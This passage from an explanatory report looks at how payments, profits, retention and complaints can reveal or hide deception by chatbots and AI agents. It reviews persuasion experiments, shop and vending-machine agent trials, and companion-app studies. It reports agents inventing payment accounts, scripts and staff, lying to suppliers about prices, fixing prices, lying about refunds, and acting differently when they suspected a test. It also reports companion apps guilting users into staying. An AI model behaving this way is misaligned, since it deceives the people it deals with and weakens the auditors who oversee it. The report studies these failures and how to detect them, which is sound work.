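Many participants in the study either missed the sponsorship labels or did not connect them with bias, so the result does not show that people did not care about the sponsorship. In a belief check, participants said whether the system had favored any products and named them. On a scale where 100% means that people named only sponsored books, the average score was 17.9% without the labels and 35.1% with them. When only some people take in a label, the gap given by the formula shrinks in proportion. If half of shop A's customers overlooked the label, its gap would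 fall from 7.2 to 3.6 points, although the deception mattered just as much to each person.

The belief check also changes which chatbot looks most deceptive. The version instructed to hide its intentions persuaded fewer people than the openly pushy version (40.7% against 61.2%), so a company that judged deception by sales would rank the secretive version as less deceptive. But its average detection score was only 9.5%.

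Salvi and colleagues then let participants choose between keeping the book and taking $1, explained which books had been sponsored, and offered the same choice again. Before the explanation, between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the group. The share then fell by about 5 points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, so perhaps one in seven of those who had chosen the book gave it up. In the search group, it fell by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points.

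The group with the warning and labels also shifted by 5 points. Either these participants had not fully absorbed the earlier warning, or the explanation annoyed them for reasons other than the information in it. Offering a second choice after an explanation is still useful in a disclosure experiment because it tests whether the same person would have acted differently. It probably underestimates the effect, since people tend to stick with what they have already chosen.

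One version of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political chatbot also disclosed its purpose. Besides the AI label, participants saw the bot's instructions, including the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. The change in opinion fell to 6.3 points, about half the change with the AI label alone. One short message about the bot's aim accompanied the whole conversation, and it may have been harder to overlook than labels scattered through a book catalog. When everybody already recognizes a machine as a machine, testing disclosure of its purpose is more informative than testing an AI label.

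### Prejudice against a competent machine

Luo and colleagues attribute their disclosure gap to prejudice. The disclosed bot was as capable as the undisclosed one, but customers thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. A student report on the experiment, *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), adds that the undisclosed bots were rated level with proficient workers in knowledge and empathy in an analysis of the recordings.

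Luo told INFORMS that bots can benefit consumers because companies save on labor and can charge less. If so, disclosing the bot may have led customers to turn down a good offer. A customer who refuses a cheap loan from a competent machine and takes a more expensive one from a person pays more because of his prejudice.

The disclosure gap, H − M, cannot show whether this happened. It is a difference in purchase rates, and it would be the same whether customers were avoiding a good seller or a bad one. Selling more loans is good for the lender, but it is not evidence that the borrowers were better off. Researchers would need to know how the purchases turned out, for example whether customers who dealt with undisclosed bots later missed payments or regretted renewing their loans.

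The customers' suspicion may also have been reasonable, even if it was wrong about this bot. A person who hears "I am a bot" has only a few seconds to decide and can judge only by the bots he has dealt with before. If most of them misunderstood him, he can sensibly expect the next one to do the same. The effect was weaker among customers with experience of AI, which fits the idea that better information reduces suspicion. But the researchers did not assign that experience at random, and people who use AI may have liked machines more to begin with.

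Concealment can matter even when the machine performs very well. If four in five buyers would have refused to deal with a machine, its identity was material to them under the FTC's approach, whatever their reasons. The debt-collection results suggest that concealment can also matter because borrowers may feel bound by a promise to a person in a way they would not by a promise to software. An AI collector that sounds human could use that sense of obligation to get paid before the rent or the electricity bill, even though the borrower had made no promise to a person.

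Customers may mind being deceived even when the gap is zero. In shop C, nine out of ten wrongly believe they are dealing with a person, and all of them buy just as they would from a machine. Some may have mentioned an illness or a divorce while discussing the order, and may be upset to learn they were talking to a machine. Because they would have bought anyway, researchers could detect this only by checking what customers believed and asking them directly whether they mind.

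## Experiments with real donations and requests

Customers in the disclosure experiments wanted something for themselves, so their decisions depended on the loan or product as well as the seller. Donors get nothing in return, so a charity appeal is a simpler test of how much a conversation can persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with professional fundraisers at raising real donations. The 2,888 participants each had a typed conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

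The researchers randomly assigned each participant a conversation partner. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 talked to 1,528 people and had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Another 1,019 people talked to one of 18 canvassers recruited from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The remaining 341, the control group, chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

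Compared with the control group, people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). The canvassers had to type every message themselves because the software blocked pasting, and they might do better face to face.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. By then neither conversation had a detectable effect on giving. There was also no detectable sign that people gave less than the control group because they resented the first appeal, though they could only have resented a deception if they had found out about it.

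The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also did not ask what participants believed, because most people in the wider project had several conversations and the question could have influenced the later ones. That reason is less convincing for the donation study, which allowed only one conversation per person. Because the study had no group that was told what its partner was and no check of what participants believed, the 21.3 pence is only the incremental effect of talking to this AI, whether or not it deceived anyone.

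### More humanlike but less persuasive

The other three experiments in the paper measured opinions about British policies before and after a conversation. In one, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI's replies as slow and short as those of expert debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions and had practiced against the AI beforehand.

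| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Time to reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Change in opinion compared with control | about 14 points | about 10 points | about 10 points |

Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points higher than the unrestricted one for human-likeness on a 100-point scale, but it changed their opinions by 4.2 points less. They also found its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less from it.

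A judge test and an outcome measure would probably rank these two versions in opposite orders. The unrestricted AI was the better persuader, but a judge looking for a machine should identify it easily because no human can type 294 words in under a second.

This does not mean that seeming human made the AI less persuasive, because the restriction also removed about two thirds of its factual claims. Any benefit from seeming human may have been too small to make up for that loss. The researchers could have separated the two effects by delaying the long messages without shortening them.

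Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes mainly from the amount of information it provides. Across their human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims was closely related to the change in opinion. But the amount of information cannot be the whole explanation, because the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive.

### False claims that did not feel like lies

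Some of those claims were false. The researchers used an automated system to extract the factual claims from each conversation and check them against the web. They also asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up" and compared the answers with the share of inaccurate claims.

Participants' feeling of having been lied to was almost useless as a guide to how much of the conversation was false. The correlation between the two was r = 0.05, which when squared means they shared 0.25% of their variation. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

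Errors in the automated checks would make the correlation look weaker than it is. Participants may also have thought a partner was mistaken rather than lying. But if deception does not require intent, a person who believes a false claim is deceived either way.

These results limit what we can learn about claim deception from either judges or payments. Judges can only report what they notice, and payments can be the same whether or not donors were deceived. Suppose a charity needs £1 to provide one school meal. One fundraiser says that £1 buys one meal, and another says that it buys ten. If each raises 40 pence per person, their donation records are identical, although the second has deceived every donor who believed the figure. To find the deception, a researcher would have to compare the transcripts with the facts and ask donors what they thought their money would buy.

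The accuracy results come from conversations about policy, so they do not show whether false claims are equally effective at raising money.

Payments are more informative about claim deception when believing a false claim directly costs people money. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz that paid participants for correct answers. They discussed each question with a partner who had secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

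People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell to 55.1%. Human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, lowered accuracy only to 62.4% when they argued for the wrong answer.

Of the participants paired with Claude, 91% recognized that it was an AI, so this was claim deception with very little identity deception. Labeling Claude as an AI would have given most of them no new information, and they would still have lost money. About half of the participants with human partners mistook them for AIs, but this made no clear difference to how often they followed their partners' advice.

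With each question, participants became about 1.6 percentage points less willing to follow Claude's wrong advice, while their response to its correct advice barely changed. Quiz takers already knew some of the answers, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.05. Someone who is sure that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* will notice when a partner denies it, but few people can check an unfamiliar statistic about government policy in the middle of a conversation.

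### Jessie and Jessie (bot)

An earlier donation experiment did record what people believed about their chat partner. For *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a chatbot using "Persuasion for Good", a collection of conversations in which people asked others to donate to Save the Children. The 790 participants earned $2 for about 15 minutes' work and could donate any part of it. Some saw the name "Jessie" beside each of the bot's messages, and others saw "Jessie (bot)".

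The label hardly affected what people believed. Of those who saw "Jessie", 34.3% thought they had talked to a human, compared with 36.1% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)". The formula for the disclosure gap assumes that people take in the label. Since so few did here, comparing donations between the two groups cannot show whether the bot's identity mattered to donors.

The bot's messages may have made the label less believable. The bot reused appeals that human persuaders had written, including one that began "My brother and I replaced birthday gifts". This claim was false, since a program has no brother, and it gave people a reason to think that Jessie was a person.

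Overall, 45% of participants donated. The odds of donating were about one and a half times as high among those who thought Jessie was human, but Shi and colleagues had not assigned that belief at random. These participants also rated the bot as warmer, more sincere and more competent. Someone who enjoys a conversation may be more likely both to think the partner is human and to give money, even if the belief does not cause the donation.

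The researchers then kept only the participants who believed the name they saw, and in this smaller sample the "(bot)" label was associated with fewer donations. But this excluded about two thirds of the "Jessie" group and about one third of the "Jessie (bot)" group, and the researchers were again comparing people who thought the bot was human with people who did not.

The people least likely to donate were those who saw the plain name "Jessie" but suspected a bot. They may have disliked what looked like concealment. If so, a clear label could make people who would have guessed the truth anyway more generous. That gain would offset some of the donations lost from people who would otherwise have believed they were talking to a human, making the disclosure gap too small.

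The order of the questions may also have affected the donations. Participants said whether they thought Jessie was human before they privately entered the final amount, so the question could have made some of them suspicious.

The final donation was still a better measure than what people said in the chat, because some participants promised $2 and gave nothing. Among participants who believed the name they saw, those who took Jessie for a human had about twice the odds of giving a different amount from the one they had stated. Shi and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted to look generous in front of another person. The Chinese borrowers described earlier, by contrast, were more likely to pay after promising a human than after promising an AI. But they owed the money, while the donors could change their minds in private without penalty.

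### A week with an unannounced AI partner

Most of these conversations lasted only minutes. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer experiment as part of their research on romance fraud, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. For a week, 22 participants texted with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The participants thought both were people, but one was an AI instructed to pose as a human. The researchers told them the truth afterward.

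On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Nobody took any money. Participants also scored the AI significantly higher on trust questionnaires.

The sample is very small, and the strength of the result depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, the figure would be about 18%. The AI also recommended a different app from the human partners, a productivity app rather than a puzzle app, and some participants may have had more use for it.

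Even a larger version of this experiment would not show how much the identity deception mattered. Participants believed that both partners were human, so that belief cannot explain why they trusted one more than the other. They may have trusted the AI more because it was better company. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener". Gressel and colleagues would have needed a disclosure experiment to measure the effect of the deception.

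Their experiment provides a rare comparison between deception in daily life and a judge test. Some participants had doubts during the week, but nearly all decided that the partner was human. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because people reinterpret small oddities once they know the truth. But judges in a three-party test also have to choose which of two partners is the machine. By that standard the AI did badly, fooling only two of 22 judges, although it had apparently deceived almost everyone during the week. The participants had enough evidence to tell the partners apart but little reason to suspect either of them. This fits Jones and Bergen's argument that judge tests underestimate deception in ordinary life.

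### What a payment adds to a rating

Many studies of persuasion only ask people how much they agree with a statement, which commits them to nothing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with behavior. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

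How much a model changed people's ratings did not predict how much it changed their behavior. In the 2025 experiment, models told to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models with other instructions. But both groups raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effects on support and on signing was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is possible.

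The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition and the behavior of people who did. This matters for measuring deception because the AI may only have prompted a supporter to sign or donate based on a view she already held, without giving her any new belief, true or false.

Payments can still show whether people will give something up after the conversation ends, which ratings cannot. Some of the people who promised Jessie $2 did not pay.

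However, a £1 bonus is a weak test of that willingness. Participants in the Save the Children study earned about £12 an hour, so £1 was about five minutes' pay, and it came from the researchers. It was hardly worth their time to look up the charity's accounts or wait a day before deciding. Christopher Russell had much more reason to be careful with the $100 he spent on Ashley Madison.

In their 2025 petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the bonus from £0.50 to £4 and let people donate part of it to the organization behind the petition. The conversations raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus overall, and by 12 pence, or about 4% of the average bonus, among people with £2 or £4. This suggests that the effect can persist as the stakes rise, but £4 is still far less than people lose to serious fraud.

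The donation experiments also don't follow statements through to a financial loss. Save the Children is a real charity and would receive the money, so a donor who heard only true claims got what she intended to pay for, even if she mistook Claude for a person. She lost no money through deception and had no obvious reason to ask for a refund. The researchers paid participants to take part in the conversation, while someone who receives an unwanted appeal at home can close the window after the first message.

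## AI agents that trade: profit compared with transcripts

The builders of the Ashley Madison bots decided in advance what the bots would say. An AI agent with a commercial goal writes its own messages and may mislead people without being told to. If it lies because lying is profitable, higher profits might be a sign of lying. In trials so far, profits have been a poor indicator of lying, because some agents told lies that earned nothing and one of the most profitable agents told none.

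### False statements in a shop that lost money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop sold real goods for real money from a refrigerator and some baskets, with an iPad for checkout. The agent's instructions were to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves.

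The shop lost money. One employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discount codes to customers who argued with it.

The agent also made false statements. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. None of these statements earned the shop anything, and the false account details could only have cost it money. An auditor who used profit to detect deception would have had no reason to examine this shop.

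The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers newer models, better tools and more vending machines. Few weeks now ended in a loss. Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes to be a rule that the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Previously, it had immediately quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Profits rose while at least some of the agent's statements became more accurate, but Anthropic changed too many things at once to show how much the rule contributed.

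Andon Labs had similar experiences with seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. By August 2025, the machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that no agent made a meaningful profit, but several deceived people. One agent, running on GPT-5, claimed that a script filled its Amazon shopping carts. When an employee asked whether it was lying, it gave the name and inputs of the script, which did not exist. Another agent invented a four-person pricing team. Its written reasoning shows it knew it had no names to give before it made some up.

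In nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found, an agent invented something to please a customer. As far as anyone can tell, the agents did this to be agreeable rather than to make money, so their financial accounts would not have revealed the deception.

### Worse prices that people did not notice

Measuring money can still reveal losses that people miss. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee had a $100 budget. Agents then advertised the items and haggled over them on Slack for a week without consulting the employees.

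Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. People carried out the deals from only one version, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. The agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other versions, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants did not know about this difference.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price, $20.05. In one case, a person's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

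The owners' ratings barely reflected this. They rated deals by Opus 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

The prices showed a loss that did not appear in people's own ratings, though nobody suffered it because the Haiku deals were never carried out. The ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. With only 28 people, a 17 to 11 split is consistent with both guessing and a moderate ability to notice. If the two ends of the fairness scale stood for buyer and seller, Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales would also have canceled out in the average.

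Anthropic could detect the loss because it knew what each item sold for when the other model handled it. This comparison does not show that anyone lied. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35, while Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Agents did say false things elsewhere. One arranging a day out with a colleague's dog mentioned moving into a new home, a detail Anthropic thinks it invented while playing a human. The day out was free, so no price could have reflected the falsehood.

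### Simulated customers and simulated money

The most detailed evidence on lying for profit comes from *Vending-Bench*, which Petersson (2025) introduced to test whether agents can run a business for a long time without losing track of it. The customers, suppliers and money are all simulated, so no person forms a false belief and nobody is deceived in the sense used so far. The results show what models will write when they have a reason to mislead, but not whether a human would believe it.

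Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. The instructions state that only the final bank balance counts. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. In the Arena, a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered, according to Inc. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6 this AI just passed the vending machine test* reports that it later credited "refund avoidance" with saving it hundreds of dollars. Openly refusing a refund may be unfair, but it deceives no one. A human customer who was promised $3.50 and heard nothing more would keep expecting the money, even if the agent had meant the promise when it wrote it.

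Newer models have mostly misled suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false price.

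The table compares average final balances in solo runs with what Andon Labs found in the transcripts, including some from the Arena.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing bids |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied about paying refunds |
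| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented past prices and competing quotes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The two models with no recorded lies about supplier prices have the highest and lowest balances, so the balance would not help identify them. The models also differ in how well they plan, buy and negotiate, and those differences could easily affect the balance more than lying did.

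Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't solve this problem. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 gave up most of the earlier deception and also performed worse. But at its highest reasoning setting, it had to condense its memory more than twice as often as Opus 4.7, which may explain some of the drop. Opus 5.5 refused to join the price-fixing that Opus 5 had taken part in, and it earned less than Opus 5 in solo runs. The refusal can't explain those lower earnings, because a model running a machine alone has no rivals to fix prices with.

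Models may also behave differently because they recognize the simulation. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model's successor, Fable 5.2, remembered reading the paper about the test, treated complaints as exam questions, placed only small orders and finished 12th. A model that thinks its customers are fake may lie more, because it thinks nobody gets hurt, or less, because it expects someone to read the transcript. Its profit and honesty in the test therefore don't reliably show how it would run a real shop.

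### Two agents with the same profit

Imagine two agents that each pay $1.35 per soda and are looking for a lower price. A supplier offers to sell to Agent A at $1.00 per soda, but Agent B gets no such offer. Both then write to the same wholesaler, which matches the price they mention, and each sells 1,000 sodas at $2.50.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing offer received | $1.00 | None |
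| Email to the wholesaler | "Another supplier has offered me $1.00." | "Another supplier has offered me $1.00." |
| Price paid per soda | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Revenue | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Cost | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit | $1,500 | $1,500 |

Each agent earns $350 more than it would have at the old price, one by purchasing better and the other by making a false statement. Their accounts are identical, just as two charities can raise the same amount when one makes a true appeal and the other a false one. The agents' emails are also identical, so an auditor can tell the agents apart only by checking the email against the offers each had received.

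Agent B might also have confused two suppliers. The wholesaler would still hold a false belief, but the agent would not have chosen to deceive it. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, the text it could draw on when writing, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible, but it can count a mistake as a lie when a model overlooks a figure in a very long context. It may also miss a lie when a model invents a number without writing down its reasoning and the true figure is no longer in the context.

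### Profit as a screening signal

Checking every statement this way is a lot of work because one simulated year produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In its real shops, Andon Labs uses other AI models to monitor the agents. To save money, it gives these models only short stretches of text, and they often cannot verify the agents' statements. A reasoning model later reviews much longer stretches.

Auditors can use financial records to decide which messages to read first. If a supplier's price suddenly falls from $1.35 to $1.00, the cause is probably in the few emails sent just before. If the agent had a real competing offer, the auditor can move on. The signal is the part of the gain that ordinary trading does not explain, so a large profit alone is not suspicious.

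Individual entries in an agent's accounts are more useful for detecting deception than its final balance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. That difference is a reason to read Opus 5's replies to customers, but it would be hard to detect in the final balance. It comes to only about $108 per run, while Andon Labs gives margins of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,338 for Sol on their average solo balances.

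Sol also finished ahead in the July Arena round, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000, according to TechFeed. Sol gave refunds, but it was not honest with its rivals. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which Sol persuaded them to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then charged $2.14. An auditor who checked only refunds would have missed that transcript.

The main weakness of screening by profit is that it can miss clumsy lies, which may earn the seller nothing. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a lower competing quote, yet it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. The made-up payment account and pricing team in the real shops earned no money either. These lies matter because an agent that lies badly today may lie better after an upgrade, and because a lie can harm a customer even if it earns the seller nothing. Screening by profit also wastes effort by flagging honest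 agents that are good at business, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Profit is even less informative when a business has hardly any customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000 and all 15 lost money. The ranking mostly reflects how little each model spent. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, while Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost about $203 each.

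Auditors can limit these problems by reading a random sample of transcripts as well as those they flag from the accounts. Suppose they have 1,000 transcripts, flag the 50 with the largest unexplained gains and find lies in 20 of them. They then read 100 of the remaining 950 at random and find lies in six. At that rate, about 57 of the 950 unflagged transcripts would contain lies, so the financial screen would have found only about a quarter of all the transcripts with lies.

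## Retention and complaint records

Outsiders can rarely read the messages a company's bots send, so they look for later signs of how the company treats its customers, such as whether they come back or complain. Both signs depend on what customers have found out, because someone who never discovers a deception has no reason to leave or complain about it.

### Repeat purchases as proof of "happy customers"

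In August 2015, Ashley Madison's owner, Avid Life Media, disputed Newitz's first estimate of how many women used the site and said that 70% of its revenue came from members making "repeat purchases". *Ashley Madison and women* (Reisinger, 2015) reports that the company offered this figure as proof that it had "happy customers".

The 70% is a share of revenue, not of customers. Suppose 1,000 men each buy a $60 package of credits. 800 never buy again, and the other 200 each spend another $700. First purchases bring in $60,000 and repeat purchases $140,000, so 70% of revenue comes from repeat purchases even though four out of five customers bought only once.

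The figure also doesn't show why the others came back. At least four explanations are possible, and they differ in what would make customers leave:

| Why customers keep paying | What would make many of them leave |
|---|---|
| They are satisfied | None of the changes below |
| They have not discovered a deception | Learning the truth |
| They pay out of habit | Having to decide each month whether to pay again |
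| They find it hard to cancel | A simple way to cancel |

On Ashley Madison, undiscovered deception could have caused repeat purchases directly. The average customer used some of his credits to write to about six bots, which never answered. If he took the silence for ordinary rejection, he had to buy more credits to try other women. Other customers probably had more success. The company stated that women had sent more than 2.8 million messages in the previous week, and if even a fraction of these came from real women, some men had a good reason to return. The 70% includes both these men and those who bought more credits because of the bots.

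Obstacles to canceling are more likely to matter for subscriptions, which renew unless the customer stops them. In its 2019 case against Match, the FTC quoted employees who called the cancellation process "hard to find, tedious, and confusing". The employees also noted that members often thought they had canceled when they had not. The company's accounts don't distinguish these members from those who chose to stay.

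A company could test some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time for randomly chosen customers, such as asking one group to confirm each renewal and giving another a one-click cancel button. But it would have to tell some customers the truth to find out how many stay because of a deception.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai let users talk with an artificial friend or partner, and most earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They had a language model hold 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps and end each one with a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now".

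In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used what the researchers classified as emotional manipulation, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some of these replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or hurting the companion, while others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, had no such replies.

These figures are shares of goodbyes, and most conversations end without one. In three sets of real chat records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye. If those rates applied to the five apps, a manipulative reply would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. Heavy users would probably see more of these replies, because goodbyes were much more common in long conversations.

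De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. They randomly chose Jessie's reply, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

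| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Needs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

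The paper's summary gives an up to 14-fold increase in engagement, which is roughly right for the number of messages. But the time people stayed rose about sixfold, by less than a minute and a half.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite. One participant suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST" after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm. An app that counts minutes and messages would record all of this as engagement.

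Grabbing the user's arm had kept people in the chat four times as long as a neutral goodbye, but in the ratings it raised the intention to quit from 46 to 74. A company that looked only at session length would count it as a success and might not notice the problem until customers left months later. The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest and did not raise the intention to quit, even though readers considered it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

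These ratings are weak evidence about real cancellations. The participants had read a single message from an app that did not exist, and people's stated opinions can be a poor guide to what they do, as the petition experiments showed. To learn whether "one more thing" leads customers to cancel, researchers would have to randomly vary the replies and follow real subscribers for months.

### Customers who know they are paying for a machine

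Everyone in these experiments knew that Jessie was an AI, and Replika's customers know the same about their companions. The share who believe the machine is human, b in the disclosure gap formula b(H − M), is therefore zero, and so is the gap. Even ten years of payments for such a companion would not be evidence of identity deception. The companion might also pass a judge test easily, but that would show only that it could deceive people about what it is, not that it deceives its customers.

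Claim deception is still possible. One of Jessie's replies was "I exist solely for you, remember?" This is false for software that talks to many people, even though philosophers disagree about whether a program can have feelings. A user can know that her companion is a machine and still believe that it is lonely when she is away. If she renews her subscription for that reason, a false belief about the machine has affected a payment.

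It is harder to say whether "I want to say one more thing" is deceptive. The program had probably prepared nothing more when it sent the message, but a language model can always generate something once the user asks. Everyone in the experiment who kept writing after this reply showed curiosity. Whether they were deceived depends on what they expected to hear, which the researchers did not ask them.

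Users may also see affection in a companion's request that they stay, when the message mainly serves the company's interest in longer sessions. The apps produced these replies after only four exchanges, so the behavior does not require a long relationship. The researchers' audit does not show that the companies intended this, and a model could have learned it from romantic fiction or from characters that users created. Under the broad definition of deception, a user who forms a false belief is deceived whether or not the company intended it.

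A belief check for companion apps should cover more than whether the companion is human. Researchers could also ask users whether the companion misses them, who reads their conversations, and whether its replies are designed to keep them in the app.

### What has to happen before someone complains

Victims of a deception complain only if they discover it, blame the company, are willing to report it and find somewhere to do so. Customers of Match who met a scammer, for example, may have blamed the scammer and not Match. A deception that nobody discovers produces no complaints.

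Complaint rates can therefore make the better deceiver look more honest. Suppose two dating sites have 1,000 paying customers each, and one has a much more convincing bot:

| | Site with a clumsy bot | Site with a skilled bot |
|---|---|---|
| Customers deceived | 200 | 800 |
| Discover the deception | 120 | 40 |
| Blame the site | 60 | 20 |
| File a complaint | 12 | 4 |
| Complaint rate | 1.2% | 0.4% |

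On both sites, half of those who discover the deception blame the site, and a fifth of those complain. The skilled bot deceives four times as many people but receives a third as many complaints. If the first site bought the skilled bot, its complaints would fall by two thirds, and a regulator could mistake this for an improvement.

De Freitas and colleagues found something similar for manipulation. Readers were no more inclined to criticize the app publicly after "one more thing" than after a neutral goodbye. Both averaged about 36 out of 100, compared with 67 when Jessie grabbed the user's arm. A company relying on complaints would thus notice the crude tactic and miss the one that worked best. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". A company that counts only the complaints it receives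 would miss that discussion.

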